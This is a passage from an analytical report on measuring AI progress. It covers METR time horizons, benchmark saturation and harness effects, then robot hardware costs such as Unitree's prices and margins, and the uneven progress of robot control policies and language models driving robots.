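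The match holds only as long as a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose about as expected over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

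Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's underlying ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's chart, so the chart may track general ability at these tasks better than it tracks minutes. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but see no reason to expect the relationship between task length and difficulty to hold for much longer tasks. If a month-long task were hardly harder for AI than a week-long one, a small gain in ability would make the horizon jump. If it were far harder, the horizon could stall while ability kept rising.

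### Changes of slope since 2024

Epoch AI reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that its index began rising faster in April 2024. Since then the best score has risen by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. If the conversion from index points to time horizons stayed the same, this speed-up would cut a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months, close to what METR observed. The two measures are not fully independent because they cover many of the same models, but METR's choice of tasks is unlikely to have created the whole speed-up. In Epoch AI's data up to September 2026, the rate since September 2024 is 14 points a year, so the faster growth had stayed roughly linear.

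A METR study from November 2026 suggests a second change, at least at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

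METR thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most useful. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

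### Why single benchmarks trace S-curves

On any test with a maximum score, steady progress produces an S-curve. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones is e^(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If C rises steadily, this ratio grows exponentially, but the score levels off as it approaches 100%.

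Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, went through most of this curve in six months. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September. The first 30 points took four months and the next 33 took six weeks, but if the scores are treated as shares of right answers, the odds of success rose about threefold a month in both periods. Three scores from two companies cannot establish a trend, but they show that a change of scale can remove an apparent acceleration.

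Once a test is saturated, it can no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. A test can also be too hard to distinguish them. Nearly all the available scores on the newest benchmarks were close to zero, so Ho and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated how difficult those benchmarks were.

The result also depends on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. A chart that mixed the two would show a 37-point gain with no change in the model. METR found smaller differences when it changed its own harness. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164, but only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates under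 the two harnesses.

### Whether 50% success is useful

An employer would not want a worker who failed half of all assignments. An agent with an independent 50% chance of completing each step of a ten-step project would finish about one project in a thousand. At 80% per step, it would finish about one in nine.

METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so the doubling time hardly depends on the threshold. It expects the same at higher reliability, but does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Success rates also vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users may therefore get work that is much more reliable than the model's average success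 rate, but only after they find out which tasks it can do.

Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon seemed to grow more slowly after o3, while the 50% horizon did not. METR found that errors in the task lengths tend to raise the 50% horizons of the best models and lower the 80% horizons of all models, which could explain part of the gap.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection, based on real work. He reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed inside the company with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. Four months is a short period, but the slower growth is consistent with METR's own findings. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse when the work was messier or when people judged its overall quality.

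### Training for the test

Companies may also make their models better at METR's tasks in particular. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A company that trained its models on similar problems, even unintentionally, could raise their horizons considerably. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors responded to criticism by saying that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* adds that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample.

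METR checked for one kind of targeting by leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, mostly because it had done very well on a few of the excluded AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. With a doubling time of four months, a 40% cut sets a model back by only about three months. Targeting would have to keep increasing to produce the trend by itself.

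METR has also found exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels, so the trend is less likely to be an artifact of one suite of software tasks. But those measurements also rely largely on tasks with checkable answers, which companies can use for reinforcement learning.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new METR measurements of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities still followed an exponential trend. Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical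 arguments.

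## How robot bodies get cheaper and better

Most measurements of AI progress come from tests that run entirely on computers. A robot also needs a body, and engineers cannot improve a body as they improved chips, by making every part smaller. Motors, batteries and sensors have still improved, partly because makers of drones and electric cars needed them too. Humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, now cost a small fraction of what they did twenty years ago. One set of prices halved about every four and a half years and another about every 13 months, but the faster fall came mostly from lower profit margins and a switch to smaller robots.

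### Why a robot cannot shrink

A smaller transistor can do the same job as a larger one because it only has to represent information. A robot that lifts boxes has to exert force, and the box does not get lighter when the technology improves. To hold a 10-kilogram box half a metre in front of its shoulder, a robot needs a torque, or turning force, of

10 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.5 m = 49 newton-metres

A humanoid robot's arm joints must support the arm itself as well as whatever it carries. The H1, a 1.8-metre humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, has arm joints that produce up to about 75 newton-metres of torque (Unitree, 2026). Even if the arm weighed nothing, each joint could support only about 15 kilograms held half a metre away. A much smaller robot would be cheaper, but it could not reach the same shelves or use tools made for adults.

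Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, proposed a formula for how fast a technology improves:

yearly improvement = K × A / d

K is the rate at which engineers everywhere accumulate useful ideas. A is how strongly performance responds to a change in a design feature such as size, and d is the number of parts that a change in one part affects, counting that part. Smaller dimensions make chips both faster and denser, but a robot has no single dimension that engineers can keep changing for decades with a similar effect.

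### Motors and gears

Electric motors work best when they turn quickly with little torque, but a knee or shoulder has to turn slowly with a lot of it. Gears convert one into the other. A 20-to-1 gear multiplies the torque by nearly 20 and divides the speed by 20, but it adds weight and friction and wears out. Running more current through the motor also gives more torque, but the heat grows with the square of the current. Doubling the torque this way produces four times the heat, even if the robot is standing still holding a box.

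The head of the American robot company Reflex told the Hindustan Times that the consumer drone industry created a market for smaller, stronger and more efficient motors, which robot makers adapt for arms and fingers. Understanding AI (2026) reports that the fastest robot at Beijing's annual humanoid games took more than 20 seconds to run 100 metres in 2025 and 8.86 seconds in 2026, faster than the human record. Better control software probably accounts for part of that improvement. A nine-second sprint is also weak evidence of how much heat a motor can shed during a working day.

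### Batteries

Electric cars have helped make batteries cheaper and better, as drones did for motors, but a walking robot has to carry its battery. A 1.32-metre Unitree model that weighs 35 kilograms runs for about two hours. Suppose the battery is a tenth of the robot's weight and power use is proportional to total weight. Doubling the battery would make the robot 10% heavier, so it would run only 82% longer. To run for eight hours, it would need a battery six times as large, which would make the robot 50% heavier. It would then need stronger motors, which would add more weight.

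Newman (2026) points out in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a wheeled robot can carry more weight than a legged one and is less likely to fall over, but it cannot climb stairs or step over clutter. Reflex's robot is two metres tall and has a wheeled base.

### Hands and touch

Newman argues that no robot hand comes close to the human hand's combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. Some robot hands have 27 degrees of freedom (separate ways the joints can bend), compared with roughly two dozen in a human hand. But a human hand also has about 17,000 touch sensors. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a single robot fingertip, but none has made such tiny sensors survive heavy use.

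Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, also considers touch the weak point. People can easily find a grain of sand with their fingers, but a robot would need new software as well as new sensors to do the same. Many jobs don't require such a fine sense of touch. Reflex uses simple pincers, which cost less than a dexterous hand and are good enough for some tasks.

### When one part changes the others

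Improving one part of a robot often makes another part worse. Unitree's H1-2 has seven joints in each arm and six in each leg, compared with four and five in the H1. It weighs about 70 kilograms instead of 47, but its knees are no stronger. Its listed speed is below 2 metres a second, compared with 3.3 for the H1.

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how much this kind of dependence slows progress. In the model, a product has many parts, and changing one part also changes the cost of d − 1 others. Inventors pick a part at random and try random new costs for it and the parts that depend on it. They keep the change only if the group's total cost falls.

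Take a single independent part whose cost, c, lies between 0 and 1. A random new cost has a probability c of being lower than the old one, and if it is lower, the average saving is c/2. Each attempt therefore saves c²/2 on average, and after many attempts, t, the cost falls in proportion to 1/t. If d parts change together, they nearly all have to turn out cheap at once, which is much less likely. The cost then falls in proportion to

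t^(−1/(γd))

Here γ is the difficulty of finding a cheaper version of a single part. The table sets γ to 1.

| Parts that change together (d) | Increase in total attempts needed to halve the cost | Fall in cost when total attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 50% |
| 2 | 4× | 29% |
| 3 | 8× | 21% |
| 5 | 32× | 13% |
| 10 | 1,024× | 7% |

If total attempts double every two years, the cost of a product with independent parts halves every two years, while the cost of one whose parts change in groups of five takes ten years to halve. If attempts rise in proportion to production, the formula becomes Wright's law.

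Some parts of a real product depend on each other more than others do. In the model, the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of the cost and determines how fast the whole product improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a product with one such bottleneck and found that its cost stayed flat for long periods, interrupted by sudden large drops. With several equally slow parts, the cost fell more steadily.

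Real engineers do better than random guessing because they learn from earlier attempts. They can also redesign a product so its parts depend less on each other, whereas the model keeps the dependencies fixed. The model is therefore better at explaining why products improve at different rates than at predicting the rate for any one product.

In *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, Basnet and Magee (2016) tested the idea on 27 technologies whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. Performance doubles in about 23 years at the slowest rate and 13 months at the fastest. For each technology, they took the 100 most-cited patents and counted six words, including "prevent", "fail" and "overcome", that inventors tend to use when describing parts that interfere with each other. Technologies with fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation was 0.56,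 which means the word count accounts for about a third of the variation in rates.

Counting words is a crude way to measure dependence, and Basnet and Magee had to leave out genome sequencing because its patents contain so many chemical formulas. Still, the ranking is plausible. Aircraft patents had the most of these words, milling machines and flywheels were also in the top five, and medical scanners were among the technologies with the fewest. The study did not cover robots, but a robot is more like an aircraft or a milling machine than a scanner, because it has to move under power and limit its weight.

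Basnet and Magee draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney to explain why chips are easier to improve than mechanical systems. Chip designers can have one circuit read a signal from another while drawing hardly any power, so they can redesign either one separately. A motor has to deliver a lot of power to the limb it drives, so engineers must match the two. High power also causes large side effects, such as heat and vibration. To save weight, designers often make one part do several jobs, which makes the parts depend on each other even more.

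### Twenty years of falling prices

One of Righetti's first humanoids cost about $1 million new in the mid-2000s. An equivalent machine from a large Chinese manufacturer now costs around $50,000, according to the Hindustan Times. For a 20-fold drop over twenty years, the price had to halve every 4.6 years, or fall about 14% a year. Compute per dollar usually grows 1.5-fold a year, which would amount to about a 3,300-fold improvement over the same period.

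The estimate compares the prices of two different machines, the older of which was a research robot. Adjusting for inflation would make the fall steeper. Judging by the newspaper's own figures, most of the drop came before the past two years, although the newspaper attributes much of it to that period. Unitree's humanoids already sold for an average of $82,600 in 2023, so if they count as equivalent machines, prices had fallen 12-fold by then and have fallen less than twofold since.

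### Unitree's average price

Unitree's average price appears to have fallen much faster. Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* reports that it fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025. That is a 72% drop, or a halving about every 13 months.

Unitree sold only five humanoids in 2023, all of them H1s, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* (2026). It introduced the smaller G1 in 2024, starting at 85,000 yuan, and the R1 in 2025, starting at 29,900 yuan. Comparing average prices across these years therefore means comparing a few large robots with thousands of mostly smaller ones.

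A shift in sales from the H1 to the cheaper G1 could lower the average price even if neither model became cheaper. Suppose Unitree sold only these two models, with the H1 staying at 593,400 yuan and the G1 at 85,000. If H1s fell from 35% of units sold in 2024 to 16% in 2025, the average price would have fallen exactly as it did. The real mix was more complicated, and some models may well have become cheaper, but the average price isn't enough to tell by how much.

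Profit margins give a better idea of what happened to costs. *宇树科技 IPO路演* (Zheng, 2026), a report on Unitree's presentation to investors, gives the gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the robot. The cost per robot is therefore the average price multiplied by one minus the gross margin.

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price (yuan) | Gross margin | Cost per robot (yuan) |
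|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 | 87.7% | 73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | 260,700 | 69.3% | 80,000 |
| 2025 | about 5,200 | 166,400 | 63.2% | 61,000 |

*宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (Zhang, 2026) reports yearly revenues consistent with these prices and sales. The cost per robot fell by only 16% in two years, a rate that would halve it about every eight years, even though the average robot had become smaller. About 97% of the fall in price came from lower profit per robot. The 2023 cost figure is uncertain because it covers only five robots, but a larger sample would still show that Unitree had a very high margin to cut.

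Competition may keep pushing prices down for a while. Unitree's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the prospectus for its share offering, warns that a price war could force the company to cut prices. But if its average price kept halving every 13 months, in about 19 months it would fall to what a robot cost to make in 2025. After that, Unitree could cut prices only as fast as its costs fell, unless it sold at a loss.

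Unitree has sold robot dogs for longer and in larger numbers, so they may be a better guide. Their average price fell from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to 30,300 in 2025, or 22%. Their gross margin rose to 57%, so costs fell faster than prices. If their margin in 2022 matched the company's overall 44%, the cost of making one fell from about 21,500 yuan to 13,100, a rate that would halve it roughly every four years. Part of the drop may come from selling more of the cheaper models.

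### Robots for research and robots for factories

Most humanoids do not yet do work that would justify an industrial price. The research firm Counterpoint, which the Hindustan Times cites, found that over three-fifths of the robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainers, researchers and companies collecting training data. Unitree's humanoid revenue grew about eightfold in 2025, largely from such customers.

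Trade in conventional industrial robots is growing much more slowly. Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that China's exports of these robots rose 18.6% year on year to 6.29 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, and that the country became a net exporter for the first time in 2025. These figures measure the value of sales, so they don't show whether each robot became cheaper or better.

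The Daily Upside's *Humanoid Robots Can Outrun Usain Bolt, But Complex Tasks Are Taking Longer* reports that JPMorgan analysts estimate a humanoid fit for supply-chain work will cost about $120,000. That is about five times Unitree's average price in 2025. Elon Musk's long-term target for Tesla's Optimus robot is $20,000 to $30,000. A $120,000 robot would fall to $25,000 in about ten years if prices halved every 4.6 years, or in two and a half years if they halved every 13 months.

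### Wear and the cost of an hour's work

For an employer, a robot's working life matters as much as its price. Before repairs, electricity and supervision, a $120,000 robot that works 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, and lasts five years costs $5 an hour, while a $50,000 robot that works the same schedule but lasts one year costs more than $10 an hour.

Making a robot last is hard because it has so many moving parts. If each joint runs for an average of 30,000 hours before it fails, a robot with 30 joints will have a joint failure about every 1,000 hours, or nearly five times a year on this schedule. Halving the number of failures requires joints that last twice as long, or half as many joints. The wiring wears out too, and Reflex wants its wires to withstand at least 20 million bends, about seven years of work at ten bends a minute.

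A cheaper robot helps an employer little if a technician has to visit it every few weeks, and there is little published evidence on durability. The American company Figure reported in May 2026 that its humanoids had sorted 250,000 packages, but that total does not show how often they needed repairs or human help. Unitree's prospectus lists endurance, safety and reliable operation in unpredictable surroundings among the obstacles to large-scale use, according to The Standard's *What is Unitree and why are China's humanoid robot makers racing to list?* (2026).

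## How robots learn to act, and why that progress has been uneven

Better robot bodies are of little use without programs to control them, and those programs have improved much faster at some skills than at others. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that engineers could fairly easily get a computer to match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but could hardly get one to see and move as well as a one-year-old. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning evolved much more recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

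Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives two later examples: the computer that beat the world chess champion needed a person to move the pieces, and today's language models can solve olympiad mathematics problems but cannot write down the answers with a pencil. By one index, the best robot-control programs improved faster in autumn 2026 than at any time in the previous two years. Yet in a test that November, none of nine leading AI models got any laundry into a simulated washing machine.

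### From recorded demonstrations to movements

A robot policy is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Many companies now use vision-language-action models as policies. These models take in text, images and information about the robot, and produce a series of actions, according to Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots*.

Google introduced RT-2, the first of these models, in 2023. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes its training. Workers controlled 13 robots from a distance, a method called teleoperation, in three test kitchens. Over 17 months, they recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations of tasks such as picking up objects and opening drawers, or about 28 per robot per working day. Google then took a model that had already learned from text and images on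 the internet and trained it to predict the workers' movements. RT-2 expresses each action as a short string of numbers for the gripper's position, its angle and how far it opens. The robot moves its arm a few inches, the camera takes a new picture, and the model produces the next numbers. A simple task can take dozens of these rounds.

Because RT-2 started from a pretrained model, it could do things that no demonstration had covered. When researchers asked the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it picked her photograph out of three, although she did not appear in the robot data. But its movements were jerky. A robot ideally gets new instructions about 50 times a second, and even the smallest version of RT-2 produced only about five.

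Newer policies are smaller and produce many actions at once. Physical Intelligence's first model, π0, has 3.3 billion adjustable numbers and plans one second of movement in 73 milliseconds, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The largest policies in wide use have about 15 billion, compared with an estimated several trillion in a leading language model. The policies' small size makes them fast, but worse at planning and coping with unfamiliar situations.

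Developers usually have to train a policy further on each difficult task. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 household challenges for robots, such as opening doors and peeling an orange. He expected them to take years, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 within months (Understanding AI counts 10). Training the robot to turn a sock inside out took 176 demonstrations, or about eight hours of data. Even with this preparation, the robot succeeded only 52% of the time and was four to ten times slower than a person on almost every task.

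A robot trained only to copy people also gets few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, so developers train some policies through practice, using reinforcement learning.

### Why dancing is easier than picking things up

Most of this practice is much cheaper in simulation, where thousands of copies of a robot can train at once and nothing breaks. At normal speed, 4,000 simulated robots together gain about 11 years of experience in a day. This works well for running and dancing. The head of the robot company Bracket Bot told Understanding AI that "the floor doesn't do anything," so the simulation has to represent little besides the robot's own body.

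A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each react differently when a robot's hand closes around them. To simulate this, developers need the correct mass, friction and stiffness for each object and must calculate what happens where the fingers touch it. A small error can determine whether the simulated object slips, so the policy may learn a grip that fails on a real one.

Even walking can go wrong when the real world differs from the simulation. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that a robot from Fauna Robotics walked well on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet. In the 100-metre race at Beijing's 2026 robot games, robots ran into a barrier instead of stopping, and one caught fire. The Hindustan Times reports that Jim Fan, director of robotics at the chip maker Nvidia, compares such robots to a blindfolded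 gymnast who performs a practised routine until a kerb or a child gets in the way.

Developers can add random obstacles to a simulation or train the robot in a world model, an AI system that generates interactive video of realistic scenes. But world models perform poorly in situations outside their training data, so someone still has to record those situations in the real world.

### The 100,000-year data gap

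Language models could learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots have no similar supply of data. In 2025 Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, called this a "100,000-year data gap". A person would take roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model. Reading 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, at 240 words a minute without a break would take nearly 90,000 years.

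Companies have started to pay for the missing data. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the main robot-learning conference in November 2026, describes Maniformer, a Chinese company founded that February. It pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with special grippers, and has collected more than a million hours (about 114 years) of recordings. At that price, 100,000 years of recordings would cost about $10.5 billion in wages, far less than the hundreds of billions that AI developers are investing in data centres.

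Robots could also collect data while they work. A fleet of 10,000 running day and night would record 100,000 years of data in a decade, or in about three and a half years if the fleet doubled every year. Goldberg favoured this route, arguing that conventional engineering could make robots useful enough to sell, and that the robots would then gather the data needed to improve them.

These sums wrongly treat every hour as equally valuable. The San Francisco start-up Asimov records its cleaners at work. It gives each customer a free first visit of three hours but charges from $10 an hour for later ones, because a second recording of the same kitchen adds less. Much of what contractors send to data companies is also unusable. Video of a person's hands leaves out the forces the person felt. Rodney Brooks argued in a 2025 essay that humanoids will not learn dexterity from video, since people rely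 heavily on touch when they handle things.

### Do robots have scaling laws?

If more data improved robots by a predictable amount, companies could calculate how much to collect. In 2024 Lin and colleagues found such a relationship in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. A robot control policy's performance with unfamiliar objects and places improved roughly as a power law of the number of objects and places in its training data. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at two simple tasks.

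Under a power law, very high reliability also requires training in far more places. Suppose the failure rate falls with the square root of the number of training places, and 30 places give a failure rate of 10%. Reducing it to 1% would take 3,000 places, and 0.1% would take 300,000.

In 2024, Sartor and Thompson combined results from many published robotics studies and found that performance improved with data, model size and compute at rates similar to those in computer vision. Their review could include only experiments that researchers chose to publish, and most of those used small models.

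The larger results come from companies that sell robots or robot software. Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its π0.5 model did better in unfamiliar homes as it trained on data from more homes. With data from about 100 homes, it nearly matched a model that had trained in the test homes. Later that year, the start-up Generalist reported that error in predicting the next action followed a power law for GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings. A lower error does not guarantee that a robot will finish more tasks. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the robot company Sunday claims that training a very large model also makes better robots.

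In August 2026 Generalist showed a newer model, GEN-1.5, learning tasks from a single demonstration. When someone covered a bowl with paper and told the robot to put a block in it, the robot removed the paper without being told to. Generalist's head, Pete Florence, took this as evidence that the ability to generalise now comes from physical data as well as language training. He may be right, but Understanding Robots found almost no independent tests of the leading American robot models, and companies choose which videos to release.

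Better evidence supports the more modest claim that broad pretraining helps. The Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained policy with policies trained for single tasks in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), reports that the pretrained policy did at least as well on nearly every task.

### Language models take the lead

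The sharpest jump in test results came from general language models that were not designed for robots. These models can control a robot by writing code. The model looks at a camera image, writes a program to move the arm, runs it, and revises it based on the result.

In July 2026 Anthropic found that its Claude models were fairly good at this, and one programmed a four-legged robot to walk slowly through a maze. General language models were much worse at controlling a robot directly by choosing each movement. On LIBERO, a set of tasks for a robot arm, the best of them succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for a specialised policy. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at direct control. Robocurve, a start-up that tests robots, found that Astra put a block into a bowl in 95% of attempts, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Astra paused for seconds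 before each movement, but it needed no robot demonstrations.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one index. The index is scaled like Elo ratings, so a policy 400 points ahead of another has 10-to-1 odds of outscoring it on the same benchmark. The index compares the best policy at each date with π0, which led in October 2024. Over two years, the leader's odds of outscoring π0 doubled about every five months. From September 2026 they doubled about every five weeks, and by late November they were about 100 to 1.

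The shorter doubling time is based on less than three months of data. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released eight days apart in November, added 281 of the roughly 380 points gained in that time. Without them, the odds would have risen about 1.8-fold instead of 9-fold. Progress in the year before the jump was also unusually slow, with a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Policies built specifically for robots stayed on the slower two-year trend throughout.

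π0 is also a weak policy by current standards, so odds of 100 to 1 against it are less impressive than they sound. On a different benchmark, run by NVIDIA, π0 succeeded in 27 of 420 trials on one set of tasks and in 1 of 220 on another. A more concrete figure from Playground is the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks, this share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months.

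Playground offers to evaluate developers' models, so it benefits from attention to its index. But an independent test published two days later also found large gains. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) had nine language models control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, lists all the scores, which include credit for partly finished tasks:

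| Developer | Earlier model | Score | November model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 |

Both earlier models came out in September, so these gains took little more than two months.

### Why the new models improved

Playground believes that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots. Across 21 language models, those with higher coding scores usually ranked higher on the robot index. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above the level its coding scores predict, which means about nine times the odds. General intelligence scores do not explain the gap either. The gap fits Playground's theory, but Playground acknowledges that public results cannot identify the cause.

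Anthropic said that an earlier model, Opus 4.7, had made progress with robots without any concerted effort toward that goal. If that is also true of the newer models, robots will keep benefiting from general AI research. If the November gains came from special training, they may be a one-time step or be limited to skills that resemble the benchmarks.

Improving the tools a model uses can matter as much as improving the model itself. Robocurve asked Astra to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms, first with its original control software and then with software that let it send several commands without waiting for a reply after each one.

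| | Original software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Computing cost per attempt | $164 | $13 |

The cost per successful attempt fell about 26-fold with no change to the model. Conversely, The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* reports that success rates drop sharply when researchers take away ready-made functions, such as one that plans a grasp, and models must write the underlying steps themselves. Some of the models' success therefore comes from the work of the people who wrote those functions.

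The mix of tasks affects the rankings too. *RoboDojo* (2026), one of the main benchmarks, has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated tasks because it did very well at those needing general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. It did badly at precise movements, and Understanding Robots calculated that a couple more tasks requiring them could have put another model first. Precision has since improved as well. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds over the next three months.

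### What still fails

On the hardest real-robot tasks in Playground's data, the best language model finishes one in ten. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in computing. Most of that pays for failures:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $11.50 and one in ten succeeds, a finished task costs $115. If 90% succeeded, it would cost about $13, even if computing got no cheaper. Playground projects that the best model will reach 90% within a year if the pace since September continues, but only about 25% at the slower two-year pace. The gap between these projections shows how little three months of data can establish.

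Skills were uneven in the humanoid test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes and was perfect at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. In the navigation task, all nine models walked the robot to its goal every time without moving a package. A separate program kept the robot balanced. But the nine models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry into the washing machine. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a model put a box on a shelf, it had pressed the box between the robot's palms without closing the fingers. In an extra test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although the instructions described it as fragile.

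Commercial robots show a similar pattern. Rivière and Denain found that robots already deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote sites, while most jobs that involve handling objects remain in the laboratory. The exception is picking items in warehouses, where roboticists told them that reliability exceeds 99%. A warehouse owner can arrange the building to suit the robot, and a person can deal with the rare item it cannot pick up. A home changes constantly, and few demonstrations show a robot coping with objects and rooms it has not trained on. At a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse that Understanding AI visited in 2026, the robot maker Galbot had to retrain its robot for every new product.

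A robot's slowness matters less than its unreliability. In a 20-hour day, a robot that is three times slower than a person does nearly seven hours of human work, and one that is ten times slower does two.

### Small errors in long jobs

If a job has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time.

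| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

A robot that makes an error in one of every hundred steps would have to cut that rate to one in ten thousand to finish 99% of 100-step jobs. If the error rate halved every year, this would take almost seven years. Even with this exponential progress, the robot would fail too often in the first few years for an employer to leave it unsupervised.

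Real robots can do better than the formula because some errors are easy to correct. If a robot notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it finishes 90% of the 100-step jobs. Robots can also do worse, since one bad grasp may make the next step harder. Current systems struggle with long jobs. According to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winning team in a Stanford contest on simulated household tasks in November 2025 completed 12.4% of the tasks in the final test and scored about 26% with partial credit.

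High reliability takes a long time to prove as well as to achieve. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that a robot with a 90% success rate in 70 trials could have a true rate between 80.5% and 95.9%. Robocurve's ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. A tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts. At four minutes per attempt, that takes 200 hours of robot time, and a person usually has to reset the scene after every attempt.

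### The example of self-driving cars

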